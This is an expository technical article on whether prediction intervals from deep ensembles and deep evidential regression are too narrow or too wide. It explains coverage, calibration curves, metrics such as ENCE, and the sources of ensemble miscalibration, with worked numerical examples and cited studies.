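# Prediction intervals from deep ensembles and evidential regression: when they are too narrow and when too wide

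## Prediction intervals and the two kinds of model that produce them

A prediction interval is a range of values with a stated probability of containing the value being predicted. Neural networks that predict numbers, such as the energy of a molecule or the price of a house, normally return a single value without an interval. Two ways to add one are deep ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, and deep evidential regression, which trains one network to output both a prediction and its uncertainty. Published tests sometimes support and sometimes contradict the common view that ensemble intervals are too narrow and evidential intervals too wide.

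### What a 90% interval means

A neural network can be trained to predict how strongly a hydrogen atom binds to the surface of an alloy, which chemists use to search for new catalysts. For one alloy, such a network predicts −0.05 electronvolts (eV), with a 90% interval from −0.35 to 0.25 eV. The true value here is the result of a slow quantum-mechanical calculation that the network is meant to replace.

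Nobody can check the 90% on this one alloy, since the true value is either inside the interval or outside it. The figure describes the long run: as Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) put it in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, the true value should fall in a 90% interval approximately 90% of the time. The stated probability is the nominal level. The share of test values that actually fall inside their intervals is the coverage. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, write the coverage of an interval rule Γ as

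C(Γ) = Prob{ y ∈ Γ(x) },

where x is the input, y is the true value and the probability runs over all the cases that the model might meet. If the 90% intervals for 1,000 test alloys contain only 700 of the true values, coverage is 70% and the intervals are overconfident, which is to say too narrow. If they contain 990, the intervals are underconfident, or too wide. The same model can be about right at the 90% level and wrong at the 50% level, which is why researchers usually plot coverage against many nominal levels at once, in a calibration curve.

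Coverage alone is easy to achieve. An interval that spans every possible energy always contains the true one, so Dewolf and colleagues argue that average width has to be reported alongside coverage. A less obvious way to get correct coverage is to give every alloy the same interval, wide enough to hold 90% of all the energies in the data set, but this gives no information about which predictions to trust.

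When an interval is too narrow, errors can pass unnoticed. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that a confident wrong answer may go unquestioned, whereas high reported uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in. In a screening exercise reported in *Clarifying Trust of Materials Property Predictions using Neural Networks with Distribution-Specific Uncertainty*, Gruich, Madhavan and colleagues (2023) started from 609 pairs of hydrogen and a catalyst surface. They kept a pair only if the predicted energy lay between −0.1 and 0.1 eV and the predicted standard deviation was at most 0.05 eV. An interval of three standard deviations, with a nominal level of 99.7%, then reaches at most 0.15 eV to either side. With an evidential network whose widths had already been corrected, 15 candidates passed the filter. Only six of their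 intervals contained the true value, even though average coverage over the whole test set was good. Gruich and colleagues reasonably attribute much of this to the inaccuracy of the underlying network, but the filter probably made it worse, because keeping only the narrowest intervals also keeps those that are narrow by mistake.

Intervals that are too wide lead to unnecessary work. Chemists often use a model's uncertainty to decide which new molecular geometries need a computationally intensive reference calculation, a procedure known as active learning. If the uncertainty is too high everywhere, they run calculations that barely improve the model. Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning*, tested this procedure with an ensemble on acrolein, a small organic molecule. After they corrected the ensemble's uncertainties, the selection reached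 similar accuracy with 4,546 fewer training points and avoided more than 20% of the redundant calculations. They ran only one round of selection on one molecule, so the exact saving may not carry over to other cases. Overly wide intervals also create unnecessary work when people review the cases that a model marks as doubtful.

### The next observation and the underlying mean

Some of the disagreement about these methods comes from confusing an interval for the underlying mean with a prediction interval, which is for a new noisy observation. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a source of uncertainty estimates in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They first tested them on a toy problem with 20 points from the curve y = x³, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. At x = 2 the curve has height 8,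 so an interval for the underlying mean should contain 8. A prediction interval should contain the next noisy point, which could easily be 5 or 11.

Suppose a trained model's estimate of the curve's height at x = 2 has an error with standard deviation 1. A 90% interval for the mean then extends 1.645 on either side of the estimate. The next observation differs from the estimate by that error plus the noise, which has variance 9. The total variance is 1 + 9 = 10, so a 90% prediction interval must extend about 5.2 on either side. Anyone who tests the interval for the mean against new observations will find coverage of about 40% and report severe overconfidence, even though the interval was exactly right for the mean.

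The gap is large in practice too. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) reports both intervals on simulated versions of standard data sets, because the true mean is known only in simulations. For a deep ensemble at the 80% level, the average width on the Boston housing data was 3.0 for the mean and 7.2 for a new observation. On a data set about concrete, the widths were 6.4 and 21.1. The paper also concludes that a deep ensemble's confidence intervals tend to be too optimistic. This conclusion is about intervals for the mean, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding about prediction intervals.

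The distinction matters a great deal for laboratory measurements and house prices, but less for energies from a quantum-mechanical calculation, because repeating the calculation gives practically the same number.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge

The toy curve illustrates the two sources of uncertainty that both methods are meant to estimate. The scatter of the points around the curve at x = 2 is aleatoric uncertainty. Another thousand points there would fix the height of the curve very precisely, but the next point would still typically land about 3 units away from it. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) used almost the same curve, with training inputs between −4 and 4 and test inputs out to −6 and 6. A model trained that way has no data near x = 6, so many different continuations of the curve fit its training data equally well. The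 uncertainty about which one is right is epistemic, and a handful of new points near x = 6 would remove most of it.

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* turns this into two formal requirements, that epistemic uncertainty must fall as the training set grows and must rise as the model becomes more flexible. It also acknowledges that epistemic uncertainty is hard to calibrate objectively, because its size depends on prior assumptions about which models are plausible. Test data help only to a limited extent, because each observed error combines noise with the model's own mistake. Coverage on new observations therefore checks the total width of the intervals, but not whether that width was divided correctly between noise and epistemic uncertainty.

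Gillis and Trappenberg call the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of model and the inputs it receives. If two alloy surfaces have identical descriptions in a network's input but different energies, the difference acts as noise for that network. With a richer description, the network could learn the difference.

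Ordinary training gives no estimate of either kind. It minimises the squared error between the network's single output and the observed values, and nothing in that objective yields a width. A mean-variance network has two outputs, a predicted mean μ(x) and a noise variance σ²(x), and its training treats each observed value as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance. The loss for one training point is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which up to a constant is

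½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

The first term grows with the variance and penalizes wide distributions. The second divides the squared error by the variance and penalizes narrow distributions where the errors are large. For an error of 3, the two terms add up to 4.5 if the variance is 1, about 1.6 if it is 9, and about 2.25 if it is 81. The minimum is at 9, the square of the error, and a variance nine times too small raises the loss more than one nine times too large. Over many similar inputs, the best variance is the average squared error, so the network can learn the noise level from data that don't include variances. A 90% interval from such a network extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the predicted mean.

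This works where there are data. Amini and colleagues note that the Gaussian loss captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. At x = 6 the network still outputs a variance, but no training point has constrained it. The variance can be too small even near the data, because a flexible network may fit its training points more closely than new ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention this kind of overfitting as a possible problem.

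### Several networks or one

A deep ensemble adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and comparing their predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train five mean-variance networks of the same design on the whole data set, each with different random starting weights and a different random data order. The five predicted means should nearly agree where the data determine the answer, but they can diverge far from the data. Their variance at a given input, called the ensemble spread, estimates epistemic uncertainty. The average of the five predicted noise variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The method requires five training runs, five sets of stored weights and five evaluations per prediction, although the networks can run in parallel. Gillis and Trappenberg describe five networks as the common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that.

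Deep evidential regression, introduced by Amini and colleagues, tries to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a single network. The network has four outputs that together describe a probability distribution over the unknown mean and variance of the Gaussian from which the observation comes. Two of the outputs act as counts of imaginary observations that support the prediction, and Amini and colleagues call these counts evidence. More evidence means a more concentrated distribution and less epistemic uncertainty. The training loss rewards a good fit and adds a penalty that grows with both the error and the evidence, so a network with large errors learns to output little evidence. A regularisation weight, λ, sets the strength of the penalty. One evaluation of the network gives the prediction and both kinds of uncertainty. In Amini and colleagues' tests on nine benchmark data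 sets, this took between 0.84 and 1.18 milliseconds, compared with 3.32 to 3.80 milliseconds for a five-member ensemble whose members ran in parallel.

Tuning λ can offset some of the saving in compute. Amini and colleagues warn that λ = 0 gives overconfident estimates and that a large λ inflates the estimated uncertainty, and they list the need to tune λ among the method's main limitations. Trying five values of λ takes about as much compute as training an ensemble of five networks, though prediction still takes little compute afterwards.

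### The common verdict

Support for the ensemble half of the verdict comes partly from computational chemistry. In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021) trained ensembles of networks that predict the energies of groups of atoms. They compared the predicted uncertainty with the actual errors in four case studies and found the ensembles "often overconfident". A review, *Neural Network Potentials for Chemistry* (2022), repeats the finding and presents evidential regression as a way to get an uncertainty estimate from one evaluation. The finding is often repeated without mentioning that Kahle and Zipoli looked at the model's own uncertainty, on data that differed from the training data. Their result is compatible with an ensemble whose full prediction intervals are the right width on inputs similar to its training data.

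Evidential regression penalizes evidence in order to widen the uncertainty, but its intervals can be wider on average than an ensemble's and still often be too narrow. In the alloy study by Gruich and colleagues, the root-mean-square predicted standard deviation over the test set was 0.168 eV for an ensemble of five networks and 0.780 eV for an evidential network with λ = 0.05. Yet the calibration curves of both methods lay mostly on the overconfident side. A few enormous values raised the evidential average, while many of the other evidential intervals were too narrow.

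Other studies report the opposite. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), the 90% intervals of an ordinary evidential network covered between 41% and 81% of the true values on the paper's smooth data sets, where similar molecules tend to have similar properties. Garain and colleagues describe their uncorrected ensembles as underconfident. Amini and colleagues note that the ensemble occasionally overestimated its uncertainty in a test on estimating distances from photographs.

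Whether an interval is too narrow or too wide depends heavily on which variance goes into it, and the method's name doesn't show which one was used. Gruich and colleagues trained each network in their ensemble on a different fifth of the data and used only the spread of the predictions, without a noise variance. The five-member "deep ensemble" in the 2026 study of molecular properties also has no noise variance, because its networks were trained on squared error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already shown on their toy curve that such a spread measures uncertainty less well than a learned variance. For evidential regression, Gruich and colleagues used only the epistemic part, so their 0.780 eV leaves out any noise the network had estimated. The data also matter. Dewolf and colleagues compared several families of interval methods, including deep ensembles, on benchmarks from various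 fields. Performance varied widely between data sets even though the training and test data came from the same source, which they attribute to data that violate the assumptions of some methods.

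## How to measure whether intervals are too narrow or too wide

### Counting coverage at each level

The test requires data that was not used to build the model, because intervals that look wide enough on the training data can be far too narrow on new data. This also rules out data used to choose the regularisation weight, decide when to stop training or correct the widths afterwards.

For each test case, the model predicts a value and a standard deviation. If the predicted distribution is Gaussian, the interval at a given nominal level extends a fixed number of predicted standard deviations to either side of the predicted value. That number is 0.126 at the 10% level, 0.674 at the 50% level and 1.645 at the 90% level. The tester computes intervals at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, finds the share of true values that fall inside them at each level, and plots these shares against the nominal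 levels to get the calibration curve. The intervals are too narrow where the curve runs below the diagonal and too wide where it runs above.

Suppose the errors really are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1. A model whose predicted deviation is always s then has a coverage of

2Φ(s·z) − 1,

where z is the number of deviations for the chosen level and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. With s = 1 this returns the nominal level. With s = 0.5, coverage is about 26% at the 50% level, 59% at the 90% level and 67% at the 95% level. The calibration curve of this overconfident model starts out at half the height of the diagonal, with 5% coverage at the 10% level. It falls furthest behind a little above the 80% level, where the gap is 32 percentage points, and then climbs steeply to meet the diagonal at 100%.

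With s = 1.41 the model is underconfident, and coverage at the same three levels is about 66%, 98% and 99.4%. The curve rises above the diagonal, with its largest gap of nearly 17 points around the 60% level, and flattens as it approaches 100%. At the 95% level, intervals that are 41% too wide produce an excess of only 4.4 points, and even infinitely wide intervals could produce no more than 5. Coverage at the 95% level alone can therefore easily reveal severe overconfidence, but it makes severe underconfidence look mild. Underconfidence is easier to see in the middle of the curve.

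Measured coverage also varies by chance. For n independent test cases and a true coverage c, its standard error is √(c(1 − c)/n). A 90% interval tested on 500 cases has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a perfectly calibrated model's measured coverage will usually fall between 87% and 93%. On 50 cases the standard error is 4.2 points, and a measured coverage of 84% is only weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow. The nine points of a calibration curve all come from the same test cases, so their errors tend to be correlated, and a curve slightly below the diagonal at every level is not nine separate findings of overconfidence. If many of the test cases are near-duplicates, such as slightly different geometries of one molecule, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

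### Two versions of the curve

The standard definition of calibration for regression doesn't mention central intervals at all. In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, a model that outputs a cumulative distribution F_t for test case t is calibrated if

(number of cases with y_t ≤ F_t⁻¹(p)) / T → p for all p in [0, 1]

as the number of test cases T grows. Here F_t⁻¹(p) is the predicted p-quantile, the value that y_t should stay below with probability p. Each quantile marks the upper end of a one-sided interval that has no lower end. The definition carries over to central intervals by subtraction: if 95% of true values fall below the 95% quantile and 5% fall below the 5% quantile, then 90% lie between the two.

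The one-sided and central curves look very different for the same overconfident model. When the predicted deviation is 0.5, as before, the predicted 10% quantile is too close to the centre, so 26% of the true values fall below it instead of 10%. Half fall below the median, as they should, and 74% fall below the 90% quantile. The one-sided curve is therefore above the diagonal on the left, crosses it in the middle and is below it on the right, while the central curve is below it everywhere. Someone who mistakes a one-sided plot for a central one could read its left half as underconfidence. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) plot both versions for an invented overconfident model in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, and choose the central one because it is simpler to interpret.

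The one-sided version does have an advantage when the predictions are biased. Suppose the predicted standard deviation is correct, at 1, but every prediction is too low by 1. The central 90% interval then covers only 74% of the true values, which looks like overconfidence. The one-sided curve lies below the diagonal at every level, with only 16% of true values under the predicted median, and this shift in one direction indicates that the predictions are biased. Wider intervals would restore the coverage, but correcting the bias would do so without losing sharpness.

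### From the curve to a single number

When comparing dozens of models, a single number is easier to use than a plot for each. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes one such number, the miscalibration area, which is the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal. A closely related measure is the average absolute gap between coverage and nominal level. In the tutorial's toy example, with eleven equally weighted levels, that average is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

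Neither figure shows whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide. For Gaussian errors and a constant predicted standard deviation, halving the correct width and doubling it give the same central miscalibration area, 0.205. A table of miscalibration areas can therefore rank ensembles and evidential networks without showing in which direction either method's intervals are wrong.

Seligmann and colleagues restore the direction by leaving out the absolute value. Their signed calibration error for regression is

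(1/M) Σ (coverage at level m − nominal level m),

summed over M levels of central intervals. A negative value means that the intervals are predominantly too narrow, and a positive value that they are predominantly too wide. The formula works only with the central version of the curve. With one-sided quantiles, the surplus on the left of an overconfident model's curve cancels the deficit on the right, and the average comes out at zero.

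Errors can also partly cancel with central intervals if a model is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. Seligmann and colleagues consider this rare in practice, but their supporting plots show only classification models. Their own regression results include a counterexample, a single network trained on building energy data with part of the input range removed. Its unsigned error was 0.247 and its signed error only 0.043. The signed error had a 95% margin of ±0.195, so the network was probably overconfident in some of the repeated splits and underconfident in others. They report both errors throughout, which is sensible.

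Another measure with a direction needs no nominal levels. Divide each error by its predicted deviation, square the result and average over the test cases:

(1/n) Σ (y_i − μ_i)² / σ_i².

The mean squared standardised error should be 1 if the predicted deviations are right. It is 4 when they are half the correct size and 0.25 when they are double. For Gaussian errors, its standard error on 500 cases is about 0.06. But it is much more sensitive than coverage to a few extreme cases. If 499 predicted deviations are correct and the last case has an error of 1 with a predicted deviation of 0.03, that case adds 2.2 to the average. This looks like gross overconfidence, although the case changes coverage by at most 0.2 points. When the average is far above 1 but coverage is close to its nominal level, the tester should look at the largest standardised errors one by one.

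Sharpness is simpler to compute because it doesn't involve the true values. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* measures it as the average predicted variance, but average interval width works equally well. Shrinking the intervals makes any model sharper, so comparing sharpness is only informative between models with about the same coverage. Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, defines a method as sharp only if it is also calibrated.

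The negative log-likelihood combines accuracy and width in one score, and lower is better. It is the training loss of a mean-variance network, averaged over test cases instead of training cases. The table gives its expected value and the other measures for models whose errors all have a standard deviation of 1. The areas and signed errors assume many closely spaced levels, and the negative log-likelihood omits a constant.

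| Predicted deviation | Coverage at 90% level | Miscalibration area | Signed calibration error | Mean squared standardised error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.205 | −0.205 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 0.71 | 76% | 0.108 | −0.108 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.41 | 98% | 0.108 | +0.108 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.205 | +0.205 | 0.25 | 0.82 |

A good likelihood doesn't imply good calibration, because an overconfident model can still score well if its errors are small. A model with errors of standard deviation 0.5 and a predicted deviation of 0.35 has an expected score of −0.03, much better than the 0.50 of the perfectly calibrated model in the table. Yet the overconfident model's 90% intervals cover only 75% of the true values.

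The interval score is a similar measure for a single interval. It equals the interval's width plus, when the true value falls outside, a penalty of 2/α times the distance from the true value to the nearest endpoint, where α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. For the alloy with an interval from −0.35 to 0.25 eV, a true value of 0.30 eV would give a score of 0.60 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.60. Any true value inside the interval would give a score of 0.60.

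Free software covers most of these calculations. *Uncertainty Toolbox* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library for regression, and *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) also lists two R packages.

### Correct on average, wrong in each half

All of these measures average over the test set, so intervals that are too narrow can offset intervals that are too wide. Suppose that every error has a standard deviation of 1, but the model predicts 0.8 for half of the cases and 1.5 for the other half. Its 90% intervals cover 81% of the true values in the first half and 99% in the second, or 90% overall. Both this coverage and the mean squared standardised error of 1.00 match those of a well-calibrated model, even though every interval has the wrong width.

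The remedy is to sort the cases by predicted deviation, divide them into bins and check each bin separately. Busk, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Network Interatomic Potential Ensembles with Calibrated Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain why the check has to compare averages within bins, not individual errors. A case with a large predicted deviation can properly have a small error, because most of a wide Gaussian's probability still lies near its centre. Only the typical size of the errors should grow with the predicted deviation. (Rank correlation between uncertainty and error, a common measure in chemistry, can't test the widths at all, since multiplying every predicted deviation by ten leaves it unchanged.)

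The expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE, turns the binned check into a number. In each bin it compares the root-mean-square error (RMSE) with the root of the mean predicted variance (RMV), and then it averages over the bins:

ENCE = average of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV.

In the example, the bin with a predicted deviation of 0.8 contributes 0.25 and the bin with 1.5 contributes 0.33. The ENCE is their average, 0.29, and the ideal is 0.

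Binning by predicted deviation can't show which intervals are too narrow or too wide, however, if the model gives every case the same width, because all the cases then fall into one bin. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for small molecules and 1.5 for large ones, in equal numbers, and that the model uses the pooled errors to set one width for all of them. The 50% interval then extends 0.54 to either side and the 90% interval 1.92. Overall coverage is right at these and all other levels. Yet the 50% interval covers 72% of the small molecules and 28% of the large ones, and the 90% interval covers practically all of the small ones and 80% of the large ones. To detect these differences, the cases have to be split by something else, such as the size of the molecule.

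Selecting cases by their uncertainty can also reveal that interval widths are right only on average. In the catalyst screening by Gruich and colleagues, the limit on the predicted deviation in effect selected a single bin, and coverage in that bin was far below the average.

### How far the metrics agree

Because there are so many metrics, a researcher could compute several and report the most favorable result. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, tested how much the choice of metric matters. They trained ensembles of five mean-variance networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets, computed 13 metrics for each ensemble, and ranked the data sets from best to worst by each metric.

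On the real data, the metrics fell into two groups. The first included the likelihood, the interval score, sharpness and plain prediction error, and the second included the metrics that compare coverage with nominal levels and, more loosely, the ENCE. Metrics within a group mostly agreed, but the rankings from different groups were partly reversed. On one data set, the ensemble scored as highly reliable on the first group's metrics and lowest of all on the second's. The same split appeared, more weakly, on synthetic data without noise. Some disagreement is expected because the first group rewards accurate predictions, while most metrics in the second mainly measure whether the widths match the errors. A claim of "better uncertainty" can therefore refer to either group of metrics.

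Wibbeke and colleagues applied four methods of correcting interval widths after training. For nearly every combination of method and data set, at least one metric improved while another got worse.

One experiment tested the metrics on predictions with known uncertainty. Each prediction was drawn from a Gaussian centred on the true value, with a known standard deviation that varied from case to case. The predictions were then distorted in four ways: shrinking all predicted standard deviations by 10%, multiplying them by factors that ranged from 0.9 to 1.1 across the cases, scaling all predicted values by 0.9, and distorting values and standard deviations together. A metric passed if it worsened by more than 3%.

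The coverage-based metrics almost always detected the uniform 10% shrinkage, and the likelihood and related metrics generally didn't, but the 3% rule explains part of that difference. If the correct standard deviation is 1, shrinking it to 0.9 lowers the coverage of a 90% interval to 86%. The expected negative log-likelihood, with its constant included, rises by less than 1%, from 1.419 to 1.431, because the likelihood is nearly flat around its optimum. The ENCE has an ideal value of zero, so almost any deterioration is large in percentage terms. Wibbeke and colleagues acknowledge that the ENCE "benefits from structural advantages".

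The coverage-based metrics did badly on the last and most realistic distortion, and for about half of the data sets they wrongly registered an improvement. Two metrics stood out across the tests. One was the ENCE. The other was the coverage width-based criterion, or CWC, which equals the average interval width divided by the range of the data, as long as coverage reaches the nominal level. If coverage falls short, the criterion multiplies this width by

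1 + exp(50 × shortfall),

with the shortfall as a fraction. A 90% interval with 86% coverage has its width multiplied by about 8.4.

Wibbeke and colleagues found the CWC the most stable metric, but they recommend the ENCE for general use. The CWC tests only one nominal level, and its result depends on the constant 50, which the user has to choose. Its multiplier also jumps from 1 to 2 as soon as coverage drops below the nominal level. On 500 test cases, a perfectly calibrated model will fall slightly short of that level nearly half the time, so its score can more than double by chance. A model with 98% coverage at the 90% level is penalized only for its extra width, so the CWC penalizes underconfidence much less than overconfidence.

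The ENCE similarly penalizes intervals that are too narrow more than those that are too wide. Intervals at half the correct width give a value of 1, while intervals at double the correct width give 0.5, and widening them further never raises the value above 1. Wibbeke and colleagues consider it an advantage that the ENCE has no settings to choose, but the user still has to pick the number of bins. They used 10 and found no substantial difference with 7 or 15.

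The number of test cases matters more. One recommendation is to use at least 500 to 1,000, with about 100 per bin, though the per-bin figure is an educated guess. Because of random variation, even a perfectly calibrated Gaussian model would have an average ENCE of about 0.08 with 50 cases in each bin and about 0.06 with 100. Differences of that size between two models in a published table may therefore be due to chance.

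A good ENCE on familiar data also doesn't guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. In *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction*, mean-variance estimates were well calibrated according to ENCE but did poorly on two other metrics, which tested how well the uncertainty carried over to new kinds of molecule.

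The ENCE also doesn't show whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide, because its formula takes an absolute value. Plotting each bin's RMSE against its RMV does show this. The plot can also show that a model is overconfident where it predicts small standard deviations and underconfident where it predicts large ones, a pattern that a single signed number would hide by averaging the opposite errors.

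## Making an interval from a deep ensemble, and what makes it too narrow or too wide

### Two recipes under one name

Papers that report intervals from a "deep ensemble" use at least two different methods. Both train several networks from different random starts and centre the interval on the average of their predictions,

μ*(x) = (1/M) Σ μ_m(x),

where M is the number of networks and μ_m(x) is the prediction of network m. Both also compute the ensemble spread,

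S(x) = (1/M) Σ (μ_m(x) − μ*(x))².

A spread-only ensemble consists of ordinary networks trained on squared error, and its 95% interval is

μ*(x) ± 1.96 √S(x).

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe this use of the spread as a common heuristic, and they proposed their own method as an improvement on it. Their networks also predict a noise variance σ_m²(x), and the interval adds the average of these variances to the spread:

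μ*(x) ± 1.96 √( (1/M) Σ σ_m²(x) + S(x) ).

*Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles* (2024) calls this a mean-variance ensemble, a more informative name because it rules out spread-only ensembles. The sum under the root makes sense because it is exactly the variance of a value drawn from the Gaussian predicted by a randomly chosen network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the ensemble as this mixture of Gaussians, then approximate it with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which makes the interval easy to compute.

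The two methods are easy to confuse, even within one paper. *NOMU* (2021), which is about model uncertainty, not data uncertainty, describes deep ensembles as networks with a predicted noise variance. But it builds their bounds from model uncertainty alone, multiplied by an adjustable factor, and allows training on squared error if the noise is the same everywhere. A smaller source of confusion is that some software computes the spread by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which makes a spread-only interval from five networks 12% wider.

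A worked example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that at one input the noise has a variance of 1, all five networks share an error of 0.5, and each network also deviates individually with a variance of 0.25. Averaging leaves the noise and the shared error as they are but divides the individual variance by five. The expected squared error of the ensemble's prediction is therefore

1 + 0.5² + 0.25/5 = 1.30,

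and this is the variance that the interval should have. The expected spread is only 0.20, because the deviations of five networks from their own average come out a fifth too small. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, a 95% interval from the spread alone covers about 56% of new observations. If each network also predicts the noise variance correctly, the total variance is 1.20 and coverage is 94%.

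### Noise that the spread leaves out

Most of the difference between 56% and 94% comes from the noise. The spread measures only how much the networks' predicted means differ, not how far the observations scatter around the mean.

More data can therefore make the coverage of a spread-only ensemble worse. Suppose that in the example a much larger training set removes the shared error and cuts the individual variance by a factor of ten, to 0.025. The predictions improve, with the expected squared error falling from 1.30 to about 1.005. But the spread falls to 0.02, so the 95% interval covers only about 22% of new observations.

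Multiplying the spread by a constant factor, as *NOMU* does, can correct the average coverage but not the widths at individual inputs. If the noise variance is 1 and the variance of the members' predictions near the data is 0.05, an interval computed from the members' variance alone needs to be about 4.6 times as wide. Where the members' variance is 1, the interval needs to be only 1.4 times as wide. Applying the factor of 4.6 there makes the intervals more than three times as wide as they should be.

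On data with almost no noise, such as quantum-mechanical energies, a spread-only ensemble can give intervals of roughly the right width if its networks' predictions differ from each other about as much as they differ from the true values.

### Errors that all members share

Networks can agree closely and still all be wrong. One reason is that they have the same design and the same regularisation, the restraints on training that keep a network from fitting its data too closely. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, a paper on what estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave out, demonstrate this on a simulated curve,

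y = sin( 1 / (5(x + 0.16)³) ) + noise,

with a noise variance of x⁴. On the left, below about x = 0.4, the curve oscillates quickly and there is almost no noise. On the right it is smooth but the noise is large. A deep ensemble failed to follow the curve on the left. Its members made the same systematic error there, so the spread stayed low.

The predicted noise variance, however, was much too high in that region. As its noise variance, each network learns the average squared error around an input. If f(x) is the true mean, μ(x) the network's prediction and σ²(x) the true noise variance, that average is

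σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))².

The variance a network learns includes both noise and the network's own systematic error, because training can't separate them. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the ensemble overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. They are right about the division, but a prediction interval uses the sum of the two, in which these errors offset each other. If an ensemble's intervals use only the spread of its members' predictions, they have no noise variance to account for the systematic error, so they stay too narrow.

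This protection works only for errors that show up on the training points, and errors caused by the training data, the other main source of shared error, usually don't. All members of a standard deep ensemble learn from the same observations, so if noise in those observations pushes the fitted curve upwards somewhere, it does so for every member.

Linear regression is an extreme case. Suppose a linear model has 20 coefficients, 100 training observations and a noise variance of 1. Least squares has only one solution, so five training runs on the same data give the same model, and the spread is zero. But a different set of 100 observations would have given different coefficients. Averaged over the training inputs, the variance of the model's predictions across data sets is 20/100 = 0.2.

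Neural networks do depend on their random starts, so their spread isn't zero. Jiménez and colleagues write the full variance of a prediction as

Var(μ) = E_D[ Var_start(μ) ] + Var_D( E_start[μ] ),

where D stands for the data set and "start" for everything random in training, including the order of the data. The first term is the average variance between networks trained on the same data. The second is the variance between data sets, after averaging over random starts. An ordinary ensemble estimates only the first term. To see how much it misses, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 data sets from their simulated curve, trained ten networks on each, and compared the variance across all 200 networks with the spread of a ten-member ensemble. The ensemble captured the part due to random starts and fell short of the total.

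The size of the missing part depends on the amount of data. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, one experiment used simulated targets based on a large data set of protein structures. Fifty networks were trained on the same targets and another fifty were each trained on newly simulated ones, so the difference between the two groups' variances estimates the effect of finite data. With fewer than 5,000 training points, finite data caused more of the variance than randomness in training did. Its share was still significant in larger data sets, because it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, more slowly than the 1/N that classical statistics would suggest.

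*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), by contrast, reports that random optimisation appears to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty in its experiments, and offers this as the reason deep ensembles work well. The two findings are compatible, since the split depends on the data, the network and how it was trained. But a user with a few hundred or a few thousand training points shouldn't assume that the part the ensemble misses is small.

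### A noise variance fitted on the training points

Overfitting can also make the estimated noise variance too low. In the linear model with 20 coefficients, 100 observations and a true noise variance of 1, least squares partly fits the noise, so the average squared error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 on the training points and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 on new observations at the same inputs. A noise variance learned from the training errors is therefore a third lower than the average squared error on new observations, and a 95% interval built from it covers only about 89% of them. The interval is too narrow because fitting to finite data makes the predictions worse and also makes the noise look smaller. The same mechanism operates in neural networks, but there is no equally simple formula for its effect, because the number of weights is a poor guide to how closely a network follows its data.

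Stopping training when the validation loss is lowest limits the damage but may not remove it. In *Beyond Pinball Loss*, Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) trained networks on a synthetic problem with a known noise level. At the best validation epoch, the predicted distributions were still narrower than the true noise, so they could not be calibrated. Calibration on the test data had been getting worse while the test loss was still improving, because the loss rewards sharpness as well as calibration. These networks used the pinball loss to predict quantiles rather than a mean and variance, so the result is only indirect evidence about deep ensembles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also proposed a prior on the mean and variance to make extreme values less likely, but left it for future work.

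### Too few networks

Even without noise and with nothing else wrong, five networks are a small sample. Suppose that the true value behaves like one more prediction from the same distribution as the five. *NOMU* mentions quantiles of the members' predictions as an alternative way to set the bounds, and the widest possible interval of this kind runs from the lowest prediction to the highest. It contains the true value only four times in six. There are six values in random order, and the true one falls outside whenever it is the smallest or the largest of them. For M networks the coverage is

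(M − 1)/(M + 1),

so an interval of this kind needs 39 networks to reach 95%.

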